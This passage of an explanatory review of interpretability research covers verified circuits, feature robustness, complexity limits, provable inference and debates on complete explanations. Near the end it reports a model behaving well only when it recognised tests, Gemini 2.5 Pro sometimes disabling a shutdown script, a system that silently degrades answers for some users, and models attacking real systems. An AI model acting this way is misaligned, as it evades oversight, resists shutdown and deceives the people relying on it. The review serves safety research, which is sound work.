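These proofs come closer to a local explanation than compact proofs do, because each concerns the network's response to particular images and slightly altered versions of them. A proved circuit is only a list of neurons or filters, and someone still has to work out what they do. For one picture of a bird, the proved circuit kept a first-layer filter that the sampled circuit had dropped. A slightly altered version of the picture differed mostly in the area below the bird, and this filter was the only one of the four in that layer to respond positively there. Hadad and colleagues suggest that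 the filter may stabilise the circuit's output, but present this only as an illustration.

### A guarantee about the search

Another weakness is that a circuit can change when researchers add or remove a few examples from the data they use to find it. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by running an existing circuit search many times, each time on a random part of the data. The method includes a component if more than a share $\tau$ of the runs select it, excludes it if more than $\tau$ reject it, and otherwise leaves it undecided.

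Suppose each run drops every example with probability $p$, and someone then changes $r$ of the examples. With probability $p^r$, a run drops all the changed examples and gives the same result as before. The change can therefore shift a component's share of the votes by at most $1 - p^r$. If $p$ is 0.9 and $r$ is 5, the largest shift is about 0.41. A component that had more than 95% of the votes would still have more than half, so five changes to the data can't reverse the decision to include it. In general, the largest number of changes that the guarantee covers is

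$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

The guarantee is statistical, because the researchers estimate the shares from a limited number of runs. It works with any circuit search and doesn't require a verifier, so Anani and colleagues could apply it to larger image networks and to GPT-2 small. Circuits for GPT-2 small needed up to 80% fewer connections at the same or higher accuracy. But the proof covers only the stability of the search, so it doesn't show that the circuit explains anything. A search that always returned the same arbitrary set of attention heads would also be stable.

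### Do features survive a change of wording?

Attribution graphs and many other explanations of language models rely on transcoders or sparse autoencoders, which only approximate the original model. Ladner and Althoff tested how stable their most active features are when the wording of a sentence changes. They took sentences from Wikipedia articles and picked one word in each, preferring words with many meanings. They then changed the text before that word at three levels:

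- For a minor change, they replaced one word with a synonym from WordNet, a dictionary database.
- For a medium change, they replaced all the nouns, verbs and other content words with synonyms.
- For a major change, a language model rephrased the text.

At each layer, they recorded the activations at the chosen word for the variants of a sentence. They drew a box around these activations, bounded by the lowest and highest value of each entry. They then searched the box for a point whose 20 most active features overlapped as little as possible with the original 20. As with circuits, the overlap is the share of all the listed features that appear in both lists.

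| Model | Method | Minor change, worst layer | Minor change, average layer | Major change, worst layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Sparse autoencoder | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Transcoder | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
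| Llama 3.2 1B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.12 |

An overlap of 0.27 means only eight or nine of the original 20 features remain, and 0.05 means about two remain. Losing features could have serious consequences if someone used them to screen requests. In one example, the sentence asked how someone could "culture a sample" using laboratory equipment. Four of the eight most active features in Gemma 2 2B had labels related to biology or health, such as "mold growth and health implications". Ladner and Althoff built a box from variants of the sentence, such as one that replaced "someone" with "somebody", and found a point in the box where all four had dropped out of the top eight.

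However, such a point may not correspond to any real sentence. A box around a few activations also contains combinations of values that none of the sentences produced, and the search looks for the worst of them. The overlap after an ordinary synonym swap is probably higher than the table suggests. The figures show that the features are fragile near real activations, but they don't measure how often rewording a prompt would mislead someone reading the features.

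### Proving that an approximation stays close

Stable features are also no guarantee of a good explanation. As Ladner and Althoff point out, an autoencoder that always activated the same harmless features would have a perfect overlap score. They therefore also check how closely the approximation follows the original. At layer $k$, a sparse autoencoder or transcoder is δ-equivalent to what it imitates on a set of activations $\mathcal{H}_k$ if

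$$\text{for every } H \in \mathcal{H}_k: \quad \big\|H - \mathrm{SAE}_k(H)\big\|_\infty \le \delta \quad \text{or} \quad \big\|\mathrm{MLP}_k(H) - \mathrm{TC}_k(H)\big\|_\infty \le \delta$$

The first condition is for sparse autoencoders ($\mathrm{SAE}$) and the second for transcoders ($\mathrm{TC}$). The double bars with the infinity sign mean the largest error in any entry of the vector. The corrected copy behind an attribution graph is exact only on its own prompt, whereas δ-equivalence limits the uncorrected error everywhere in the box.

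The verifier treats the difference between the original and the approximation as one network, much as Hadad and colleagues' paired encoding does. Ladner and Althoff repeatedly adjust $\delta$ to find the smallest value the verifier can prove. They also search the box for the largest actual error, so the true worst case lies between these two values. The method also worked on a sparse autoencoder with 131,072 features for Llama 3.2 1B, which has about ten times as many parameters as GPT-2. For minor changes of wording at layer 1, the typical proved limit was 0.225 and the largest error found was 0.055.

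For GPT-2's sparse autoencoder, the proved limit on the error at layer 1 was below 1, about as large as the changes that rewording causes in the model's own residual stream. The limits grew so much in later layers that Ladner and Althoff doubt the features there are still meaningful. The actual errors they found grew too, so the larger limits don't come only from the verifier's conservative estimates.

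### Retraining for a tighter bound

Ladner and Althoff then retrained GPT-2's sparse autoencoder at layer 6 with a penalty on the size of the possible errors across the whole box. The proved limit fell by about 90%. The average number of active features fell from 74 to 14, so activations have shorter descriptions.

After retraining, the limit was still large, with a median of about 50, while the median distance from the centre of a box to its sides was only 0.69. Retraining also made the autoencoder somewhat worse at reconstructing unaltered activations. In a separate experiment with boxes of a fixed size, retraining cut the median limit from 320 to 95 when the boxes extended 0.1 in each direction, but raised it from 11 to 30 when they extended only 0.01. The original autoencoder might therefore be better for explaining one answer to one exact prompt.

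The verifier can also prove that some features stay among the 20 most active. It calculates the lowest and highest activation each feature can have in the box. A feature is guaranteed to stay in the top 20 if fewer than 20 others can reach its lowest value. Even after retraining, only two or three of the original 20 features passed this test.

The instability may come from GPT-2 itself rather than the autoencoder, since GPT-2 changed its next-token prediction for 21% of the minor rewordings. If the model processes two sentences differently, a faithful explanation should change too. The low overlap scores alone therefore can't determine how much of the instability comes from the model and how much from the approximation.

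The guarantees also don't extend to the whole model. Ladner and Althoff built a separate box at each layer from the activations they had recorded there. They did not prove that every rewording of the sentence produces an activation inside the box, so one they hadn't tried could produce an activation outside it. To connect the layers, they would have to prove that every activation in one layer's box leads to an activation inside the next layer's box. They have proposed this but not yet achieved it. The proofs also don't cover how features at different layers combine to produce an answer.

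| Method | Model | Claim proved | Input set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compact proofs (Gross and colleagues) | Transformers with one layer and one attention head | The model picks the largest number at least 95.3% of the time, on average across 151 models | All 16.8 million sequences of four numbers from 0 to 63 |
| Compact proofs (Wu and colleagues) | Networks with one hidden layer | The network combines permutations correctly at least 95% of the time, for 45 of 100 networks | All 14,400 pairs of permutations of five objects |
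| Input-robust circuits (Hadad and colleagues) | Image networks with 8 to 72 neurons or filters to choose from | The circuit's output stays within δ of the network's | Chosen images and all slightly altered versions |
| Patching-robust circuits (Hadad and colleagues) | The same image networks | The circuit's output stays within δ for all replacement values that nearby images can produce | Chosen images, with replacement values from all slightly altered versions |
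| Certified circuits (Anani and colleagues) | Larger image networks and GPT-2 small | With high statistical confidence, the decision to include or exclude a component does not change | All datasets that differ from the original by a limited number of examples |
| δ-equivalence (Ladner and Althoff) | Single layers of language models with 124 million to 2.6 billion parameters | The sparse autoencoder or transcoder stays within δ of what it imitates | A box around the recorded activations of reworded sentences |

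## What stops these proofs from reaching a frontier model?

Hadad and colleagues proved circuits in image networks with at most 72 parts to choose from, and Ladner and Althoff could cover language models only one layer at a time. Faster computers alone won't extend these proofs to a frontier model. There are too many possible circuits to search, and a verifier's bounds get looser with every layer. Nobody can state formally which prompts or answers mean the same thing. Outsiders also can't see a company's weights or confirm which model answered them.

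### Searching for the circuit

A network with $n$ components has $2^n$ possible circuits, because each component is either in the circuit or out of it. For 1,000 components, that is about $10^{301}$ circuits. That is too many to try, so what matters is whether a faster method can find a small one.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied this for MLPs, with each neuron as a component. They proved that their basic problem is NP-complete: given a network $M$, one input $x$ and a size limit $u$, find a circuit $C$ of at most $u$ neurons with $C(x) = M(x)$. Anyone can quickly check a proposed circuit by running it, but no known method finds one in time that grows only as a fixed power of the network's size, such as its square or cube, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

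If the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, the problem moves into $\Sigma_2^P$, a class that is probably harder still. Even checking a proposed circuit then requires showing that no input produces a mismatch.

Finding the smallest circuit is hard even in shallow networks, and under standard assumptions no fast method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest. Finding a small set of neurons whose removal changes one answer is also NP-complete. Counting the circuits that match the model on a single input is at least as hard as finding one, so a researcher who has found one has no efficient general way to learn how many others there are.

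Adolfi and colleagues also found some easy problems. One is to find a quasi-minimal circuit, which must contain at least one neuron whose removal breaks the match. The researcher puts the neurons in any order and considers the circuits made of the first $k$. The circuit works with all the neurons and presumably fails with none, so at some point adding one more neuron makes it work. A binary search finds such a point by repeatedly halving the range. The researcher then knows that this neuron matters to the circuit, but most of the others could be superfluous.

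Adolfi and colleagues argue that the popular methods that remove one component at a time are unlikely to be solving the hard problems, because they run quickly, and are better suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. This would help explain why published circuits often contain unnecessary parts and change with the search settings.

### Is one answer easier to explain than all of them?

One might expect that explaining a single answer is easier than explaining a model's behaviour in general. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, had compared types of model by how hard it is to compute explanations for them. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, extended the comparison to local and global explanations. Their explanations consist of input features, not circuits. A set of features $S$ is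 sufficient for a prediction if fixing those features guarantees it, whatever values the others take:

$$\text{for every } z: \quad f(x_S;\, z_{\text{rest}}) = f(x)$$

A global explanation is a set that is sufficient in this way for every input $x$. The table shows how hard it is to find the smallest sufficient set.

| Type of model | For one prediction | For all predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | Easy | Hard (coNP-complete) |
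| Decision tree | Hard (NP-complete) | Easy |
| MLP | Harder still ($\Sigma_2^P$-complete) | Hard (coNP-complete) |

"Easy" means the time grows only as a power of the model's size. For a coNP-complete problem, one counterexample proves that the answer is no, but confirming a yes may take exponentially long.

For neural networks, local explanations are harder to find than global ones because a model has only one minimal global explanation, while a single prediction can have an enormous number of minimal local ones. Suppose a model approves a loan if an applicant meets at least 10 of 20 criteria, and someone meets all 20. Any 10 of the criteria are sufficient for the approval, so there are 184,756 equally small local explanations. The global explanation is all 20 criteria, because each is decisive for some applicant, but it gives this applicant no information about their own approval.

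It is easy to find out whether changing one feature could flip an MLP's prediction on one input, but hard to find out whether this holds for every input.

Adolfi and colleagues found the opposite ordering for circuits, where single answers are easier to explain than general behaviour. The two results are compatible because the explanations have to meet different requirements. Adolfi's local circuit has to match the model in only one run, with the other neurons switched off. Bassan and colleagues require a local explanation to hold for every value of the remaining features, which is much closer to a guarantee. Patching-robust circuits also have to hold for every value that the removed parts could take, so they probably resemble the harder case.

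### What hardness does not show

These worst-case theorems rule out a fast method that works on every network, but the networks on which fast methods fail may look nothing like a trained language model. Logical satisfiability is the textbook example of an NP-complete problem, yet existing programs routinely solve very large practical cases of it. Adolfi and colleagues point out that researchers could translate the local circuit problems into satisfiability problems and use the same programs.

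Training might also give networks a structure that makes circuits easier to find. Adolfi and colleagues accept that this is possible, but think the evidence so far is against it, because existing search methods often give inconsistent or unfaithful circuits. That evidence is indirect, since a method can perform badly because it is poorly designed rather than because the problem is hard.

The theorems also concern strict versions of the task. Many of the constructions use outputs that are either 0 or 1, and Adolfi and colleagues leave open whether allowing a small error in the output would help. In practice, an explanation doesn't have to be the smallest possible, and the smallest circuit can be a poor description of the mechanism, as in the six-part XOR network. The results are therefore a good reason to doubt that anyone will find a fast method that always returns the best circuit, but a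 weak reason to doubt that someone could find a useful circuit for a particular answer.

### A million checks

Even if a researcher settles for a good circuit rather than the best one, every step of the search needs a proof that the circuit matches the network. Hadad and colleagues work out how many of these checks three search procedures need. On handwritten digits, their search for input-robust circuits took an average of 612 seconds to make one pass through 34 neurons, or about 18 seconds per check. The last column applies that speed to a million components.

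| Search | What it finds | Checks for a million components | Time at 18 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search | A quasi-minimal circuit | About 20 | 6 minutes |
| One pass through all components | A quasi-minimal circuit, usually smaller | 1 million | 7 months |
| Repeated passes until nothing more can go | A locally minimal circuit | Up to about 1 trillion | 570,000 years |

A million components is a small number for a language model. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model by current standards, has nearly half a million MLP neurons, not counting attention heads or token positions. However, researchers could spread some of the work across many machines.

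The procedure that Hadad and colleagues use to approach the smallest possible circuit scales even worse. It looks for small groups of components from which every faithful circuit must include at least one member, then computes the smallest set that includes a member of each group. Their experiments considered groups of up to three components. There are 6,579 possible groups of that size among 34 neurons, and about $1.7 \times 10^{17}$ among a million components.

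The 18 seconds is the least realistic number in this calculation, because each check gets harder as the network grows. The same search on a 72-filter network that recognizes everyday objects took about 41 seconds per check. The version that only tested sample images finished the entire search in about a quarter of a second.

### Why the bounds loosen

For a large network, the verifier may never reach a useful answer, however long it runs. It encloses the possible activations in shapes that are slightly too big, and attention makes the excess much worse because it multiplies uncertain quantities together. Each head multiplies queries by keys, uses the softmax function to exponentiate the products and turn them into attention weights, and then multiplies those weights by value vectors that are also uncertain.

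An attention head might divide its attention between two tokens, with weight $w$ on one and $1-w$ on the other, where $w$ could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8. If both tokens carry the value 10, the output is always 10. But a verifier that bounds the two terms separately gets 2 to 8 for each, and so 4 to 16 for the output, because it doesn't account for one weight falling when the other rises. More careful methods track some of these relationships, but tracking all of them takes too much computation.

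The excess then compounds across layers. If each layer made the enclosure 1.5 times too wide, it would be about 130 times too wide after 12 layers and $8 \times 10^{16}$ times too wide after 96, where the bound would still be true but would allow almost any output.

Ladner and Althoff report that enclosures carried through a whole language model often become too loose to show anything about faithfulness. Their plan to link separate boxes for each layer would avoid this, but at layer 6 of GPT-2, with its retrained sparse autoencoder, the boxes they used are still about five times too small. Making them bigger would also require a bigger box at the next layer and raise the guaranteed error. They could also give the verifier more time or retrain the language model so that small changes in its input have smaller effects. Retraining might work, but the proof would then apply to the new model,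 not the one that gave the answer being explained.

### Which prompts mean the same?

A guarantee covers a set of inputs that someone has to specify. For images, a reasonable set is all the versions of a picture in which no pixel changes by more than a tiny amount, since a person will see the same picture. Text has no equivalent, because adding the one word "not" can reverse a request, while a complete rewrite may ask for the same thing.

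In the ideal version of their method, Ladner and Althoff use a dictionary to list each word's synonyms, then include every point between the vectors that represent them. They do this because listing every possible sentence is impractical. A 20-word prompt with five options for each word has about 95 trillion versions.

The resulting set is too large because it contains mixtures of word vectors that correspond to no text, so the proof may fail because of an input that nobody could type. It is also too small because it leaves out any paraphrase that changes the order or number of words. A dictionary synonym also may not be a synonym in context. For example, "smart" can replace "bright" in a sentence about a student but not about a lamp.

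The output has the same problem. A guarantee about a model's advice against an operation would have to cover every answer that gives the same advice, and only those answers. A developer could train a second model to classify whether two answers agree, and a verifier could in principle include that model in the proof. But the proof would then guarantee only that the second model classifies the answers as agreeing, and its classifications are sometimes wrong.

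The explanation must also be stated formally. To prove that "the model advised against surgery because of the patient's age", someone must first specify which activations represent the patient's age and what counts as "because". Proving that a sparse autoencoder stays close to the model doesn't supply these definitions, since, as Ladner and Althoff note, its features may not include the relevant concept.

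A guarantee can be restricted to one exact prompt so that it doesn't have to cover paraphrases, but then it doesn't show whether the same reasons would hold if the user had changed a comma.

### Which computation produced the answer?

Every method that proves something about a network starts from its weights. The developers of the most capable models keep those weights secret, so only they could produce such a proof, and users would have to trust them on both the proof and the model it describes.

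Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) addresses the second of these. At present, a user can't check that a response came from the model the developer names. A routing service might have substituted a cheaper model, or an attacker might have altered the text in transit. The paper proposes using a zkSNARK, a short cryptographic proof that a computation was carried out correctly, which can keep some of the inputs secret. The developer first publishes a commitment, a value that ties it to a particular set of weights without revealing them. It can then prove that a given response came from the committed model while keeping the weights secret.

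In November 2026, Anthropic open-sourced FlashProve, a prototype that works on mixture-of-experts models. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the overhead as 70 to 95 times, which is far too much for everyday chat but might be acceptable for a few disputed answers.

Less demanding checks offer weaker assurance. In October, Anthropic reported in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that it had built a separate prototype that runs on its production systems and checks that outputs come from a particular set of weights. It had also begun signing all its internal token traffic, which revealed one rare and harmless fault. The company now calls this work "inference verification" because it thinks there are several ways to get high assurance, not all of which involve a proof. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), such checks would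 let auditors tell whether the running model is the one that outside evaluators tested or a modified version to which the results no longer apply.

A zkSNARK shows that a certain computation produced the output, but it doesn't explain what the computation was doing. A guarantee about an explanation still needs this link between computation and output, because otherwise the explanation may describe a different model from the one that produced the answer. In principle, a developer could use the same cryptography to prove that secret weights pass some public test of an explanation, but this would require the computation for both kinds of proof.

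Even when the right weights are used, they may not be the only cause of an answer. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* reports that, according to the system card for Anthropic's Claude Fable, the system would silently degrade its behaviour if a separate classifier detected someone using the model for frontier AI development. An explanation that covered only the model's ordinary computation could miss the reason for a poor answer.

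Rounding causes a smaller mismatch. Chips keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a sum. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 twice gives 1,000, because each result rounds back down, but adding the two 4s first and then adding 8 to 1,000 gives 1,010. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, such differences can change which one the model produces. A proof that assumes exact arithmetic may describe a slightly different computation from the one that ran. MIRI's *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that software can predict and reproduce this rounding exactly, so this part of the access problem looks solvable.

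### Models with fewer connections

Developers could build models that are easier to explain, rather than wait for verifiers that can handle existing ones. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron therefore had just a few connections, whereas almost every neuron in an ordinary transformer is connected to every entry of the residual stream.

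They then wrote 20 simple tasks and, for each one, searched for the smallest set of parts that could still do it when the rest were fixed at their average values. One task was to close a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that had opened it. The circuit works like this:

1. In the first layer, one neuron detects any quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
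2. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark.
3. The head copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where it determines which mark the model predicts.

A person can follow every connection in this circuit. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models that predicted text equally well. One model computes how deeply nested a list is by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over the text so far. From that model's circuit, the team correctly predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and cause the model to get the depth wrong.

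Sparse connections should help with at least two of the obstacles, because they leave fewer candidates to search and fewer uncertain terms for a verifier to add up at each step. However, the OpenAI team tested their circuits by ablation and did not prove bounds for them. A sparse model also needs roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as an ordinary model of the same ability, partly because chips are designed for matrices with few zeros. Larger sparse models offered a better trade-off between capability and simplicity, but the team had trouble keeping circuits simple beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

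A frontier model built this way would be prohibitively expensive, so the team also tried to connect a sparse model to an existing ordinary one. They trained "bridges", which translate the activations at each layer of one model into those of the other. A researcher can then change an understandable part of the sparse model and use the bridges to make the corresponding change in the ordinary model. In early experiments, this altered its predictions in the expected direction. But as with transcoders, the explanation describes a copy and applies to the original only as far as the bridges are accurate.

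### Attributions built into the model

Guide Labs, a start-up, took a different approach with Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters that it released in early 2026. Just before the model scores the next token, it has to express its internal state as a sum of concepts. About 33,000 of these have labels that the developers supplied in training, and about 100,000 more are concepts that the model found for itself. A remainder holds whatever the concepts don't capture. The score of token $v$ is then

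$$s_v = \sum_i a_i\,(d_i \cdot w_v) + r \cdot w_v$$

Here $a_i$ is the strength of concept $i$, $d_i$ its direction, $r$ the remainder, and $w_v$ the vector the model uses to score the token. Because the formula is a sum, each concept's contribution to the score is exact. A sparse autoencoder added to a finished model can only approximate these contributions. Guide Labs reports that the concepts account for over 84% of the contribution on text the model had not seen.

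This proves less than it seems to, because it covers only the last step of the computation. It can show that the concept "contract law" added 3 points to a token's score, but not why the concept was active. The transformer layers below determine that, and they are as opaque as in any other model. The label may also be wrong, since a concept trained on legal texts could respond to formal language in general. Splitting an ordinary model's score into one term for each attention head and MLP has the same limits. Steerling's advantage is that its terms have names and a user can remove one to see what changes.

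Guide Labs also says the model can trace its output to training data. To show that certain documents caused an answer, someone would have to retrain the model without them.

### Estimates in place of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, aims to reason from a model's weights without requiring a proof. Christiano, Neyman and Xu set out the approach in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022). A proof has to allow for the worst combination of everything it hasn't examined, whereas a heuristic explanation assumes that quantities are unrelated until someone points out a connection.

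Suppose a model fails only when two neurons are active together, and each is active on 1% of inputs. A verifier given only these rates must allow for the neurons always being active together, so its bound on the failure rate is 1%. A heuristic estimate multiplies the two rates and gets one in 10,000. If someone then notices that both neurons respond to legal language, the estimate goes up. Unlike a proof, the estimate can be wrong, and further arguments can raise or lower it.

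The same reasoning can run through a whole network. If the input to a ReLU is a sum of many roughly independent terms, it approximately follows a bell curve. With a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the average output is

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ReLU}(z)] = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.4\,\sigma$$

One can calculate this from the weights without running the network on any input, and then use the result for the next layer. Errors in different terms tend to cancel instead of adding up, which avoids the runaway growth that makes a verifier's bounds useless.

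The approach is most attractive for rare failures, because detecting one that happens once in a billion prompts by sampling would take billions of prompts. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared alternatives to sampling on transformers with one, two and four layers. One group of methods searches for inputs that produce the rare output, then corrects the estimate for having favored those inputs. The other fits a distribution to the model's internal values and extrapolates to the rare case, which is closer to what ARC wants. Both did better than plain sampling, and searching for inputs did best.

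ARC has since explicitly aimed to match the accuracy of sampling with the same amount of computation, using only the network's structure. It has had the most success with wide MLPs with random weights. Trained networks are harder because training creates connections that the presumption of independence ignores, and explaining these networks requires finding those connections. In January 2026, ARC released AlgZoo, a collection of trained networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters each, as a challenge because it could not yet fully explain many of them.

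For a single answer, such an estimate could replace some of the sampling in a statistical test of how often an explanation would fail under rewording. Someone would still have to define which rewordings count. ARC also doesn't require its explanations to be readable. An explanation of a model's behaviour might be as long as the model itself, and useful only to the program that computes the estimate.

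## Should researchers still aim for complete explanations?

Proofs are far from scaling to frontier models, and researchers disagree about whether a complete explanation is still worth aiming for. Most of the debate is about understanding a whole model completely. Completely explaining one answer is a smaller goal, and some arguments against the larger one don't apply to it.

### Can a paragraph explain a terabyte?

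Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argue in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that researchers want a description of a huge model that is both detailed and short enough for a person to keep in mind, and that these goals are incompatible. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes and a paragraph takes up less than a kilobyte, so a one-paragraph explanation would have to be about a billion times smaller than the model. If a summary that short could capture what the model does, they argue, the model itself could probably be far simpler.

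Hendrycks and Hiscott expect even a longer summary to miss the rare cases where no simple rule gives the right answer, and those are often the dangerous ones. They point out that meteorologists don't predict the weather by tracing every molecule, and recommend studying patterns of activity across many neurons instead of individual neurons and circuits. Hendrycks has a stake in this conclusion because he helped develop representation engineering, a method of this kind.

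The comparison of sizes is weaker than it looks, because much of a model's size may go to storing facts, and one can explain how a dictionary works without repeating its entries. An explanation of one answer needs only the facts the model used. For the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Arora and colleagues' circuit had 257 neurons out of nearly half a million. The argument about rare cases is stronger. An explanation of one answer to one exact prompt can ignore rare cases, but they matter when someone asks whether the same reasons would hold for a slightly different prompt.

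Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue from the field's track record. They cite a neuron in BERT that seemed to have a clear role until researchers tried another dataset, where it responded most strongly to quite different sentences. They also cite a circuit study of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. The study took months, and the parts it identified did worse when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns "roughly nonexistent", which is too harsh. Their list of failures includes saliency maps, which highlight the important parts of an input and come from a different line of research, and it leaves out attribution graphs, which Anthropic had published two months earlier. But Rai and colleagues later found that a circuit for one variant of a task often fails on another, which supports the point about format.

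### The case for optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi state the opposite view as a conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which holds that people can understand the algorithms that neural networks learn when they generalise. They argue that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed unless this is true.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network that handles new inputs well must have picked up regularities in its training data. Regularities let a short description replace a long list of observations, so the network contains structure that an explanation could express. They call the ideal account of a model's behaviour in terms of this structure its "ur-explanation", which a faithful explanation has to match.

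This is a good reason to expect structure, but less reason to expect that people can understand it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand, and that a model may have memorised some answers or may rely on a loose collection of rules of thumb. The field's need for the conjecture is also not evidence that it is true.

Cammarata offers more direct evidence, describing the improved version of InceptionV1 as the first non-trivial network that Cammarata feels able to mostly understand. Cammarata also reports that neurons in far larger language models, including Kimi K3 with its trillions of parameters, are about as legible as those in Qwen3-32B. If so, researchers can study networks directly by watching data pass through neurons and circuits and having AI agents test many explanations.

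A feeling of understanding is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful, and InceptionV1 only classifies images. Cammarata also wants researchers to treat each neuron and circuit individually instead of reducing them to a few summary numbers, which would make the account very long. Cammarata could therefore be right that the parts can be understood, while Hendrycks and Hiscott are right that nobody could understand the whole.

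### Why Google DeepMind's team changed course

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had stopped pursuing near-complete reverse engineering of AI models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) says the team now picks problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measures its progress on "proxy tasks", objective tests that researchers can run on today's models.

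The change came partly from the team's experience with sparse autoencoders, which it had worked on for much of 2024. At first it tried to reconstruct activations more accurately with fewer active features. The scores improved, but the team couldn't tell what a lower error meant for anyone who wanted to use an autoencoder. It learned much more from practical tasks. The table combines the team's results with one on harmful requests that Hendrycks and Hiscott report.

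| Task | How sparse autoencoders did |
|---|---|
| Classifying inputs unlike those in the training set | Mostly no better than ordinary probes, against the team's prediction |
| Detecting harmful intent in a user's request | Worse than a simple baseline |
| Making a model forget something | Poor results |
| Stopping a model from recognising that it is being tested | No better than simple steering |
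| Discovering something unexpected inside a model | Useful, for example in finding a hidden goal or signs of planning |

In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says that autoencoders are good at suggesting hypotheses when researchers don't know what is going on, but that simpler methods beat them when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change. Someone investigating a strange answer often doesn't know what is going on, so autoencoders could still help early on.

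The team's main example of useful interpretability comes from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour and found a rate of 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. Anthropic's researchers compared its activations on prompts such as "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user", and subtracted the difference while the model ran:

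$$x \leftarrow x - \alpha\,(h_{\text{test}} - h_{\text{real}})$$

Here $x$ is the model's activation, $h_{\text{test}}$ and $h_{\text{real}}$ are the activations on the two kinds of prompt, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%, which is good evidence that the 0% was misleading. Getting this evidence required no circuit or complete explanation. The 8% is less certain, because the correction was only partial and the subtraction may have changed the model's behaviour in other ways.

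In some cases the team didn't need to examine a model's internals. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read its chain of thought, which suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they added an instruction that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to judging interpretability this way. It argues that methods that use a model's internals require more resources than the baselines they compete with, so only research that beats the baseline survives, whether or not it produces understanding. A commenter on the original post objects more broadly that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world.

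Nanda and colleagues partly agree. They think some of the field should do open-ended research, though they disagree among themselves about how much. But they expect too many researchers to choose open-ended work because they enjoy it, so they recommend checking after about two weeks whether an idea has made progress. They also accept that a proxy task can test understanding, such as by checking a prediction derived from an explanation. An explanation of a single answer could pass such a test if it correctly predicted the effects of new interventions.

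The autoencoder results are strong evidence against relying on one popular tool for certain jobs, but much weaker evidence that complete explanations are impossible. Nanda and colleagues don't rule out complete explanations, but their advice has a drawback for anyone who wants guarantees. They are wary of tiny models such as GPT-2 small because findings from them may not carry over to frontier models, yet most of the existing proofs about explanations concern models of that size or smaller.

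### Anthropic's new priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December), Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the past year, it has moved towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on detecting misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words, and on finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour.

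One reason is that developers may soon learn less from what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and Lindsey also cites a similar trend in GPT-6 Astra. Another reason is that models have recently attacked real systems. Investigators of these incidents want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or what in its context drove the decision, and Lindsey considers these natural questions for interpretability. The team also wants to anticipate how training will affect a model's alignment.

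The team still does some basic research on model cognition at several levels of abstraction and on how models generalise from their training. Anthropic continues to describe the team's goal as being able to explain the behaviour of large language models.

These are reasons to do urgent work first, but they don't show that the older goal was unreachable. They also expose a weakness in DeepMind's advice to try the simplest methods first. Reading the chain of thought was enough to explain why Gemini resisted shutdown, but it may not be enough for a model that does more of its reasoning without writing it out. Editing the prompt would still work, though investigators would have fewer clues about what to edit.

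### When is partial knowledge enough?

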